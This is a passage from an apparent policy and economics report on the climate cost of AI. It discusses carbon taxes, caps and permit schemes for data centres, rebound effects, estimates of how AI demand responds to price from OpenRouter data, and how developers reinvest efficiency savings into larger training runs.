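Hebous and Vernon-Lin prefer a single carbon price for the whole economy, coordinated across countries. Until that exists, they suggest taxing data centres' electricity at 3.2 cents per kWh, or 5.2 cents if the rate also covers the health effects of air pollution. The tax could raise up to $18 billion a year. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, object that a tax on electricity penalises data centres that run on clean energy. Hebous and Vernon-Lin partly meet this objection by proposing credits for companies that contract for zero-emission power.

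Other writers have proposed taxing FPO or tokens. The tax base determines which kinds of saving lower a company's bill:

| Tax on | Fewer results | Less compute per result | Better chips or cooling | Cleaner electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens | Yes | No | No | No |

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax to replace government revenue lost if AI displaces workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out that halving the compute behind 1,000 tokens would halve a tax on floating-point operations but leave a token tax unchanged. They consider this an advantage because the same tokens displace the same amount of work. But it is a drawback for the climate, since a company would get no tax benefit from a more efficient model.

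A carbon price also misses some of the damage, including the local harms that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses. Utilities build power stations and lines for the demand they expect from data centres. If that demand falls short, regulators may let them recover the money from all customers, including households whose use has not changed. Data centres that cool with drinking water can also compete with residents for it. A single national rate would misprice such harms, because a litre of water matters far more in a drought than when reservoirs are full. The paper suggests aiming any AI tax at damage that existing environmental taxes miss, so that the same harm isn't counted twice.

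### Extra use as a benefit

Gillingham and colleagues count rebound as a benefit to the people who use more. A tax on the damage can deter the extra use that isn't worth its pollution while allowing the rest.

Suppose better software halves the energy of a query from 0.48 Wh to 0.24 Wh, and the provider cuts the price from 0.2 cents to 0.1 cents. Two customers are now each considering an extra query. If a tonne of CO2 does $85 of damage, each extra query does 0.0009 cents of damage.

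- The first customer thinks the query is worth 0.15 cents. Buying it leaves the customer 0.05 cents better off, more than 50 times the damage.
- The second thinks it is worth 0.1005 cents. The gain is 0.0005 cents, which is less than the damage, so society would be better off without this query.

Both customers buy without the tax, but the tax raises the price to 0.1009 cents, and only the first still buys. The tax removes the rebound that does more harm than good and leaves the rest. Emissions may still be higher than without the extra use, but every additional gram comes from a query that somebody values at more than its full cost, so an economist would no longer see rebound as an environmental objection to efficiency.

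Gillingham and colleagues go further and argue that policies meant to "mitigate" rebound are "likely counterproductive", because they aim to reduce energy use when the goal should be to make people better off. This argument depends on somebody pricing the pollution or at least checking that it is minor. It would hold even if rebound were large, although they expect rebound rarely to exceed 60%.

*Power Hungry*, an IMF paper by Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), makes a similar comparison for the world economy. It estimates that AI's electricity use up to 2030 would raise emissions by 5.5% in the United States and 1.2% worldwide under current policies. Modern Power Systems reports that, at $39 a tonne, the extra emissions would cost $50.7 to $66.3 billion, which implies 1.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes. That is less than the income from the half a percentage point that AI might add to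 global growth each year. At $85 a tonne the cost would be $110 to $145 billion, still small beside 0.5% of annual world output, which is over $500 billion. The result therefore depends much more on the growth forecast than on the carbon price.

The IMF called the social cost of AI's emissions "minor compared with the expected economic gains" but added that the emissions worsen a worrying build-up, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* (2025). It also said countries would not share the gains equally. If the gains exceed the social cost, the winners could afford to compensate the people harmed by climate change, but they have no reason to do so without a tax and a decision to spend the revenue on compensation.

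The welfare argument also makes two assumptions that hold less well for AI. Gillingham and colleagues infer that people benefit from extra use because they choose it, but users do not choose the AI answers that search engines add by default. A carbon tax would apply to those answers too, but 0.0009 cents is unlikely to change a search company's plans. The second assumption is that the price covers the provider's other costs. If a company sells queries below cost to win customers, some people will buy queries that are worth less to them than the resources used, and a tax on only the climate damage won't correct that.

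### Limiting the amount

Blake Alcott, an ecological economist, made the best-known case for limits in 2010. He started from the IPAT equation, which splits impact into population, affluence and technology. Most environmental policy tries to lower impact by reducing one of these factors, usually technology. But the other factors can grow and cancel the gain, as traffic did for the hypothetical translation service described earlier. Alcott proposed limiting impact directly and letting the three factors adjust. *A panacea to unsustainable consumption?* (Kelly, 2024) reviews the research that followed.

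That service's emissions rose from 480 kg a day to 720 kg as its traffic grew to three million documents. Under a tax of $85 a tonne, its daily tax bill would have risen from about $41 to $61, which a growing company could easily pay. Under a cap of 480 kg, it could have processed only two million documents a day with electricity of the same carbon intensity. To process the third million, it would have needed electricity that emitted 267 grams per kWh instead of 400, a further efficiency gain, or a permit from another company. Efficiency still matters under a cap because it determines how many documents the service can process within the limit.

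A tax sets the price of a tonne of emissions but does not limit the total, so governments may miss their target if demand grows faster than they expected. A cap with tradable permits fixes the total, though the permit price can swing sharply. Kelly reports that in other respects the detailed design matters more than the choice between a tax and a cap.

Wiesner and colleagues, drawing on Alcott, write that caps "ensure sustainability by definition". That holds only if governments set the cap at a sustainable level and cover every kind of damage that matters. Kelly found that existing carbon markets tend to have lenient caps because governments want to protect important industries. Kelly also found no example of a cap on minerals. Caps on carbon, sulphur pollution and fish catches exist, so the difficulty is mostly political.

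Wiesner and colleagues suggest limiting the energy available to data centres, or giving people and institutions "compute budgets". A personal budget of 100 Wh a month, for example, would cover about 417 median Gemini prompts or 18 deep problem-solving requests. They also suggest prioritising uses with clear social value, such as cancer research, renewable energy and climate modelling, and restricting the use of reasoning models for holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment. Developers would have to justify their systems against a framework such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the costs and benefits would be reassessed periodically.

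"Frugal" AI applies sufficiency to a single project. A developer first asks whether the task needs AI at all, then picks the smallest system that does it well enough. The French standards body AFNOR included the first question in a 2024 specification. Marks, MacCormack and Li (2026), in *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact*, cite a comparison of programs that sort text into categories, in which avoiding neural networks made the work over 23 times faster with a 5% loss in performance. A frugal developer would ask whether anybody needs that last 5%, while efficiency research would usually look for a way to keep it with less computation.

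Marks and colleagues (a computer engineer, a media scholar and an artist) go much further. They see degrowth, a planned reduction in consumption, as the only sustainable path and would keep language models only if they were "modest, streamlined, and useful for purposes other than profit". They also suggest that most models would dwindle if prices included the climate damage. The worked example above gives little support for that, because a tax of $85 a tonne adds less than 1% to a 0.1-cent query. Anyone who wants AI use to fall sharply for environmental reasons needs a cap, a much higher estimate of the damage, or an argument about harms other than carbon.

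Bornstein and Bedi offer something closer to the market. Regulators would give each large AI company free allowances for the power it uses in inference, and companies could sell or save any they did not need. The formula is:

Allowances = company's output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FPO the company performs, the benchmark is the power allowed per unit of compute, and the assistance factor lets regulators favour companies that use clean energy, for instance. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in the scheme uses less compute than it would otherwise. In their model, the best amount of compute for a company is

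x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

where *a* is the cost of a unit of compute, *b* is the price at which the company could sell the right to use it, and *k* describes how quickly extra compute improves the model. Without the scheme, *b* is zero. If *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, compute falls by 29%.

The proof treats a company's allowances as a fixed number, but in the proposal they grow with the company's output. A company as efficient as the benchmark would eventually receive one more allowance for each extra one it used, so it would lose most of its incentive to use less compute. A more efficient company would earn surplus allowances by growing. The scheme rewards efficiency, but the total can keep rising, so despite its name it is not a cap in Alcott's sense. It also leaves out training, because Bornstein and Bedi feared that limiting it would harm research.

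### Objections to limits

Ranking uses by social value is harder than Wiesner and colleagues' examples suggest. The same model plans holidays and helps cancer researchers, so a provider would have to inspect people's requests to tell these uses apart. Someone would then have to decide how to rank a disabled traveller's trip planning or a laboratory's poorly designed study, and companies would lobby over every category. A price avoids the need for ranking, but it gives more weight to people with more money. Personal budgets are more equal, though Kelly notes that monitoring each person's consumption could look draconian in democratic countries. If people could sell unused budget, nobody would have to judge what it was for, and light users would gain some income.

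Economists would add that a cap on AI alone could be an expensive way to cut emissions. If the cap stopped a million median queries, each of which would have left the user 0.05 cents better off, users would lose $500 and emissions would fall by 0.104 tonnes, a cost of about $4,800 per tonne. Many other industries could cut a tonne for far less. For AI answers that nobody wanted, the cost per tonne would be close to zero, because users would lose almost nothing. A broad emissions cap avoids the problem by letting companies make the cheapest cuts first, in any industry.

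A limit in one country can also push data centres to another, which raises emissions if the new grid is dirtier. Economists call this leakage. Hebous and Vernon-Lin want governments to coordinate to prevent it, and Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away free to avoid what they call "AI leakage". A tax on tokens, charged where customers live, would be harder to escape because moving the data centres would not change the tax, but it would not reward efficiency. Alcott preferred global caps, which Kelly considers best in theory but politically very difficult. Kelly also cites carbon-pricing research suggesting that countries acting alone can make international agreement easier later.

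The European Union (EU) already has a declining cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Power companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. If data centres in the EU use more electricity from gas, power companies need more allowances, the allowance price rises, and other companies under the cap emit less. If the number of allowances were strictly fixed, rebound in European data centres would not increase total CO2 emissions under the cap. Efficiency gains would not reduce the total either, because they would free allowances for other companies to use.

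In practice, the EU cancels some surplus allowances, so using less electricity can still lower total emissions a little. Cheaper cuts also make it easier for governments to agree on a tighter cap. The EU's cap does not cover chips made in Asia, water use or queries answered from data centres in other regions. But critics who object to rebound on climate grounds need to explain why the cap does not deal with it for electricity generated inside the EU.

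### Emissions avoided elsewhere

Supporters of AI argue that any limit should account for the emissions AI prevents in other industries. AI programs forecast wind and solar output, adjust heating in buildings and find shorter routes for lorries. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly 5% of energy-related emissions and several times what it expected data centres to emit. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, food and cars alone, compared with data-centre emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

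Both estimates describe what could happen under favourable conditions. The IEA assumed that companies overcome barriers such as missing data and skills shortages, and noted that nothing currently ensures they will. Stern and colleagues assumed that AI speeds up the switch to products such as alternative proteins and electric cars. Comparing these estimates with the electricity data centres already use therefore means weighing possible benefits against actual consumption.

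The emissions AI avoids and the emissions it causes also come largely from different systems. Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026) and found that most concerned older kinds of machine learning, while chatbots and image generators were driving the growth of data centres. About a quarter of the claims cited published academic research, and over a third cited no evidence. Suppose a program that controls heating avoids 10,000 tonnes of emissions and causes 10, while a chatbot causes 5,000. Together they save 4,990 tonnes, but the heating program alone would save 9,990, so its savings are not a reason to run the chatbot.

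Rebound can also reduce savings in the industries that adopt AI. Rottenberg and colleagues add in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* that AI can make existing equipment obsolete sooner. *Expert Assessment* quotes an agriculture specialist who can imagine AI "supercharging" the Jevons paradox on farms. It also notes that if AI increases economic growth, resource use may rise despite the efficiency gains. Marks and colleagues cite a study which concluded that digital technology as a whole raises energy use. These critics have good grounds for rejecting an estimate that counts AI's help to wind farms and ignores its help to oil companies. However, they have not shown that AI's net effect is harmful, because none of them has measured it.

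A general carbon price would make much of this dispute unnecessary. At $85 a tonne, a factory that uses AI to avoid a kilogram of emissions would save 8.5 cents in tax and pay 0.0009 cents on a median query. Useful applications would be profitable without anybody estimating what would have happened otherwise or deciding whether the factory or the AI company deserves the credit. A cap on data centres alone would not favour useful applications in this way. If it covered the heating program and the chatbot equally, it might stop the more useful one, so advocates of such caps also need a way to rank uses.

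### Who is responsible

Green AI gives most of the responsibility to researchers, who choose their methods and review each other's papers. Economists assign it to the state, which has to set the price. Because the tax makes wasteful methods more expensive, companies and users can then follow their own interests, and researchers have no special duty beyond doing useful work. Who finally pays is a separate question. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that one answer may involve a developer, a company that adapts the model, a data-centre owner and a customer, and the one that receives the tax bill can often pass it on.

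Advocates of sufficiency also want the state to set binding limits, but they expect developers to decline some projects and users to do without some services. Marks and colleagues blame corporations more than engineers. They write that many engineers hold good values but work on products that their employers want to expand. Appeals to individual users have little effect on carbon. Somebody who gives up ten median queries a day avoids about 380 grams of CO2-equivalent a year, which would be taxed 3 cents at $85 a tonne.

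A company that limits itself may lose customers to rivals that don't, which is a strong argument for rules that bind every company. Wiesner and colleagues leave computer scientists the job of producing standard, public figures for the energy, carbon and hardware behind each system, which both a tax and a cap would need.

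## How demand for AI responds to lower prices

Whether more efficient AI uses more compute in total depends mainly on how many more tokens customers buy as tokens get cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Most estimates for AI come from one marketplace, and they range from almost zero to nearly two.

### The condition for backfire

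Let *c* be the compute needed for one token. Suppose the price falls in step with *c*, so that halving the compute halves the price, and suppose demand has a constant elasticity η (the Greek letter eta). The number of tokens sold is then proportional to c^(−η). Multiplying tokens by compute per token gives the total:

Total compute ∝ c^(−η) × c = c^(1 − η)

If η is below 1, total compute falls as *c* falls. If η is exactly 1, the extra use cancels the saving. If η is above 1, total compute rises, an outcome called backfire. The table shows what happens when the compute per token halves.

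| Elasticity (η) | Growth in tokens | Change in total compute | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | −43% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 1.52 times | −24% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 0% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 2.14 times | +7% | 114% |
| 2.0 | 4 times | +100% | 300% |

At an elasticity of 0.6, halving compute per token reduces total compute by 24% instead of the expected 50%, so about half of the expected saving is lost. The difference in total compute between elasticities of 0.6 and 1.1 grows as efficiency improves. After a thousandfold fall in compute per token, total compute would be 94% lower at 0.6 and twice as high at 1.1.

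The formula assumes that the whole price falls. Better energy efficiency alone lowers the price much less, because the provider also pays for chips, buildings and staff. The electricity for Google's median prompt costs about 0.0024 cents, or 2.4% of the 0.1-cent price assumed earlier. Suppose a new chip halves the electricity per token but costs as much as the old one and runs at the same speed. If the provider passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 1.2%. At an elasticity of 1.1, use rises by 1.3% and total electricity consumption falls by 49%. For small savings, rebound is roughly the elasticity times electricity's share of the price. Even if electricity made up 10% of the price, backfire would require an elasticity above 10.

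Software that halves the time a chip spends on each token saves chips as well as electricity. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI credited software of this kind when it cut prices in July 2026 by 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna. One of OpenAI's models had found calculations that it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

Energy savings can also increase AI use without changing its price. If a data centre has a fixed grid connection and a queue of customers, its operator can use the freed power to run more chips. The site then uses all the electricity its connection allows, however strongly demand responds to price. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Google's chief executive describing the company as "supply constrained" in mid-2026, and Amazon's saying it could not meet all its demand.

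### How far prices have fallen

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cheapest model at each level of a benchmark score and found that the price of a model as able as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Three of the four economists published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In passages quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they attribute the fall to models that need fewer parameters for the same ability, better hardware and software for running them, and competition between providers.

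Token prices are an unreliable guide to the compute used to produce the tokens. Competition can lower the price while the compute per token stays the same. Token prices can also fall while computing gets more expensive. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that prices for tokens and for renting GPUs moved in opposite directions in 2026.

Not every price has fallen. Tunguz reports that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Claude Opus 5. But AIMultiple, which compares software prices, reports a drop among cheaper models: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens, down from $2.25 for GPT-5.6 Luna two months earlier.

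### Estimates from OpenRouter

Researchers studying how AI demand responds to prices have mostly used data from the marketplace OpenRouter, because it publishes prices and daily token counts. Its customers are mainly app developers, and programming accounts for about half of recent use. It handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as one Microsoft service processed in a single quarter of that year.

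The main difficulty is separating the effect of price from that of quality. Better models cost more and also attract more customers, so a simple comparison makes price look unimportant. Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying open models, whose developers publish the parameters, so many companies can host the same model at different prices. They used 32,539 daily records of the tokens each host sold and the price it charged.

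A comparison of all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for lasting differences between models raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5. Halving the compute per token would cut total compute by 20% at the low end of that range and raise it by 45% at the high end.

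Demirer and colleagues concluded that there was "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects", although these figures look like weak evidence for backfire. They reasoned that customers can easily switch between hosts of the same model, so one host's sales respond to price much more strongly than the whole market's do. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. The first cuts its price by 10%, and its sales rise to 112 million while the second host's fall to 91 million. The first host's elasticity is about 1.1, but total sales grow by only 1.5%, so the whole market's elasticity, measured against the average price, is about 0.3.

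Some of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers' choices. The software picks the host, partly by price, unless the customer picks one. The estimate also excludes closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, because their prices seldom change and are nearly the same everywhere.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower figure, based on OpenRouter's records of 100 trillion tokens. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06, and the paper concludes that demand is relatively insensitive to price. But the estimate compares different products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, cost about 38 times as much per token as a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen and had roughly 9,000 times the use. The estimate has the same flaw as the 0.55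 that Demirer and colleagues rejected, and it shows mainly that customers pay for quality. The paper also notes signs of a Jevons pattern among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but does not test for it.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, included closed models. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, and such changes made up only 0.02% of the price variation in 27 weeks of data. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products. A group's average price varies more, though partly because customers switch between the models in it. The estimated price elasticity of demand was 0.78.

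That result depends on Lisk's guess that the whole market was twice the size of the use recorded on OpenRouter. If the market was instead 1.5 times the recorded use, the elasticity rises from below the backfire threshold to 1.10, which is above it.

### The discounts of summer 2026

OpenAI provided something closer to an experiment when it halved the price of Terra and Luna on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. With the list-price cuts that took effect on 30 July, the total reduction was 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched on the same day and kept at full price, rose by only 11%, so the increases for Terra and Luna were mostly a response to price.

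Dividing the logarithm of the growth in tokens by the logarithm of the fall in price gives an elasticity of about 1.88 for Terra and 1.14 for Luna. These figures are rough because the discount was smaller for the first three days. They also cover only two models, so some of the growth may have come from customers switching from the hundreds of others available.

OpenRouter estimates that about three-quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in token share came from other companies. The two models went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens, while rival companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points. This calculation cannot show how many tokens switched, because shares always add up to 100%. Rivals' share would have fallen by about 6.6 points even if every extra Terra and Luna token had been new use and no other model's token count had changed. It fell by less because rivals' token counts rose slightly.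 Total use on OpenRouter evidently grew during the discount, but some of that growth would have happened anyway, and some may have come from customers who had been buying directly from OpenAI.

When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, though the list-price cuts stayed. Over the next six days, use averaged 1.38 times its level during the discount. Only 32% of the customers who had tried the two models kept using them, so a minority of heavy users must account for the increase. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that tokens cannot be stored, so customers could not stock up during the discount, as shoppers often do before a slump in a shop's sales. Some developers seem to have built the models into their products and stayed when the price went up. An estimate based only on the days around the increase would have missed this.

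The table applies each estimate to a halving of compute per token, as if it held for the whole market.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity | Change in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.06 | −48% |
| Lisk | Groups of one company's models | 0.78 | −14% |
| Lisk, smaller assumed market | The same groups | 1.10 | +7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11 | +8% |
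| OpenRouter, Luna | One model before and during a discount | 1.14 | +10% |
| OpenRouter, Terra | One model before and during a discount | 1.88 | +84% |

Every elasticity estimate above 1 includes customers who switched between sellers or models, so the short-run elasticity of the whole market is probably below 1. This supports the optimists, at least over days and weeks.

### Slower responses

Firms take time to decide whether to use AI, and Demirer and colleagues say that backfire could still occur over longer periods. A company without an automated help desk cannot respond immediately to a price cut, but it may build one the next year because of the lower price.

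Launches of cheap new models give some evidence that lower prices increase total use. Demirer and colleagues plotted the use of leading models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. When Google released the fast, inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash, use of other models hardly changed and the total grew. The same happened with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which one popular coding app offered free. Some of the growth may have come from people who already used AI elsewhere, but the contrast suggests that cheap models expand the market more than better models sold at the same price as their predecessors.

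Token use has grown far more over a longer period than the short-run estimates can explain. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses data on customers' AI spending from Ramp, a business payments company, and reports that token use rose 11.1-fold while prices fell by 43%. At an elasticity of 1.1, that price cut would raise use only 1.9-fold. Tunguz also reports a 4.7-fold rise in spending, which implies that the average price fell by 58%, but even that would raise use only 2.6-fold. Either demand responds far more strongly to price in the long run, or most of the growth came from something else, such as better models and software agents that use many tokens per task.

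If demand was also growing for other reasons, dividing growth in use by the fall in price gives an upper limit on the elasticity. When prices fall and spending stays flat, use must be rising about as fast as prices are falling, which points to an elasticity of at most 1. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports this pattern in spending on tokens at OpenRouter but reads it as an elasticity approaching zero. An elasticity near zero would make spending fall almost as fast as prices.

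OpenRouter's totals earlier in 2026 look similar. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that token volume nearly tripled between March and June, while OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter charges a flat percentage, so customers must also have paid about 60% less per token, and their total spending rose by roughly 20%. If compute per token fell as much as the price, total compute also rose by about 20%, much less than token volume.

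Much of that fall came from customers switching to cheap Chinese models, which grew to more than half of all use. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, notes that an index of token spending can fall when customers switch, even if no provider cuts its price. The average price therefore depends partly on what customers choose, so treating it as the cause of their choices overstates how much they respond to price.

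### Buying better models with the savings

In 2025 customers mostly moved to more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million prompt tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, even as the price of a given level of ability fell steeply. The median benchmark score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year.

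The price elasticity of token use doesn't capture switching to better models when prices fall. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 a month on a billion tokens to summarise documents. A year later, an equally good model costs a tenth as much and uses a tenth of the compute, but the firm instead buys a billion tokens a month from a better model with the same price and compute use as the old one. A researcher who compared the firm's token use with the price of the original level of ability would find an elasticity of zero and predict a 90% saving in compute. The actual saving is zero and the rebound is 100%, though the firm gets better summaries for the same money.

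In a report on how businesses use its models through software, Anthropic found that capability seems to matter more than cost, and that the most common tasks tend to cost more. This fits with firms spending the savings from lower prices on better quality, though, like the comparison of prices across models, it doesn't isolate the effect of price.

Demand for better models is also limited. Demirer and colleagues found that nine-tenths of tokens in December 2025 went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best models scored above 0.7. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens, while search-engine optimisation customers paid $1.40. If cheaper models already do simple tasks well enough, using them saves compute, and users have little reason to upgrade.

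Many people don't pay per token. Chatbot subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and users of free versions pay nothing, so neither group's bill falls when the provider saves compute. The provider decides whether to keep the saving, raise usage limits or offer a larger model. The elasticities measured on OpenRouter are therefore weak evidence about these users.

### Rebound in other uses of energy

Rebound is usually smaller for familiar energy services such as household heating, cooling and driving. In a 2007 assessment for the UK Energy Research Centre, the energy economist Steve Sorrell estimated that direct rebound for these services in rich countries is generally less than 30%. Paul Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whole economies in 2021 and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings.

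A direct rebound of 30% corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.3 when the saving is small and energy is the whole price. The AI estimates that control for quality are between 0.8 and 1.9, although switching inflates them. There are good reasons to expect demand for AI to respond more to price than demand for heating or driving does. A household that is warm enough gains little from more heating, and driving takes time as well as fuel. Sorrell thought that backfire was more likely for general-purpose technologies such as steam engines and electric motors, especially when producers adopt them and the technology is still spreading. Machine learning fits that description better than a domestic boiler does.

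The size of the rebound also depends on what the efficiency gain saves. A chip that saves only electricity might produce a direct rebound of 2 or 3%, far below that for cars, because electricity is a small part of the price of a token. An algorithm that saves both chips and electricity could produce a rebound close to 100%. General estimates of energy rebound are a poor guide to either case.

### Data that could settle the question

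A better estimate needs records of all the AI a customer uses, from every supplier, so that switching suppliers doesn't look like growth in demand. Payment companies such as Ramp see a firm's bills from many suppliers, but the bills don't show how much compute each supplier used. Suppliers would also have to publish the compute or energy each model uses per token, because small and large models use different amounts.

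The price changes must also come from something other than demand. A provider could lower the price for a randomly chosen half of its business customers and keep it low for a year or more. If that half then used much more AI than the other half, counting all suppliers, lower prices would be the cause. Randomising by country or region would also capture firms that start using AI only because the price fell, which an experiment on existing customers would miss.

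Price increases can also help show how demand for AI responds to price. Willison reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on 1 December 2026. Google announced the increase in advance, so some customers will have prepared for it, and many can switch to a rival. A fall in Gemini use would therefore not, by itself, show much about overall demand for AI. It would be more useful to measure how the same customers' total AI use, across all suppliers, changed over the following year.

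## Whether savings go into larger models and longer reasoning

Growth in AI's use of compute comes from developers as well as from customers who buy more tokens when prices fall. A developer that learns to train a model with half the compute can train the same model for half the money or spend the same amount on a better one. The largest developers have mostly chosen the better model, but that doesn't show how much of the growth in their compute use the savings caused.

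### Why a developer might spend the whole saving

The choice depends on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when developers train them with more compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so each extra point takes about 12% more compute.

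Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any score. A developer that had planned to spend $10 million to reach 40% can now get there for $5 million, or reach 46% for $10 million. Its choice depends on how much an extra point is worth to it. If a point is worth $1.2 million, the developer would have stopped at $10 million with the old method, because the next point would have cost about that much. With the new method, the next point after 40% costs only $0.6 million, so it keeps going until it has spent $10 million. The whole saving goes into a better model, and the rebound is 100%.

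This result holds only if every point is worth the same. If customers pay much more for a model that solves 60% of the tasks than for one that solves 40%, the developer will spend more than $10 million, an outcome known as backfire. If 40% is good enough for them, the developer will keep some of the saving. Amodei thinks higher scores are so valuable that companies spend "more, not less" after an improvement, and that the gains end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models". He has made such decisions himself, but he was also arguing for limits on chip exports to China, and that case is easier to make if chips stay valuable.

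### How fast the compute for a fixed result falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations on two standard text collections from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with Amodei's guess of about 4-fold and another estimate of about 3-fold.

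The agreement doesn't settle how fast progress is. Epoch AI's newsletter puts it at around 10-fold a year once the later stages of training are included, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and warns that the data are poor. Developers often don't publish how much compute they use, and they can tune models to do well on a benchmark without much improvement elsewhere. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

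Some of these savings depend on someone scaling up first. Distillation, for example, needs a stronger model to imitate. Better designs can also save more in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design for language models, in a run of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny by current standards, so the effect may not continue at the same rate. If it does, a field that had kept its models small would have seen much smaller efficiency gains.

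### What happened to the largest training runs

Epoch AI tracks the largest training runs. The growth rates below come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and its separate studies of training power and training time.

| Quantity | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in a leading training run | 5 times |
| Cost of the run | 3.5 times |
| Power drawn during the run | 2.2 times |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times |
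| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 times |

Multiplying the growth in power by the growth in run time shows that the electricity used by a leading run grows about 3.1-fold a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in chips' energy efficiency gives 3.6-fold. The two estimates agree fairly well, though they use different data and periods.

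A developer that wanted only to reproduce last year's best model would use about 24% of last year's electricity, given algorithms that need a third of the compute and chips that are 1.4 times as efficient. The training run it actually carries out uses 310 to 360% of last year's electricity. At the top of the industry, none of the potential saving has lowered electricity use per run.

Reinvested savings explain only a small part of that increase, however. If developers had kept their budgets constant, better value for money would have let them buy 1.49 times as much compute each year. Because the chips also used less energy per operation, electricity use would have risen by only about 6% a year. The rest of the growth came from budgets, which rose 3.5-fold a year. Efficiency could still be behind the larger budgets if it persuaded companies to spend more.

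The growth rates are also less certain for recent models. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, charts the record-setting runs in Epoch AI's database and finds that power rose about twentyfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and August 2026, or only about 1.6-fold a year. A comparison that starts from one model can differ from a trend fitted to many, and companies don't disclose the power of every run. But Epoch AI also notes in its newsletter that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better training data the most likely reason. Developers may have moved some of their spending from the main run to experiments and inference. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI's power, so the largest run shows only part of where the savings went.

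Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI calculates that leading runs will last about nine months by around 2027, and that longer runs aren't worthwhile because a developer would do better to wait for improved methods. Developers will then have to accept slower growth in compute or use more chips at once. If they use more chips, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a little over 0.1 in 2025.

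### Longer prompts, reasoning and agents

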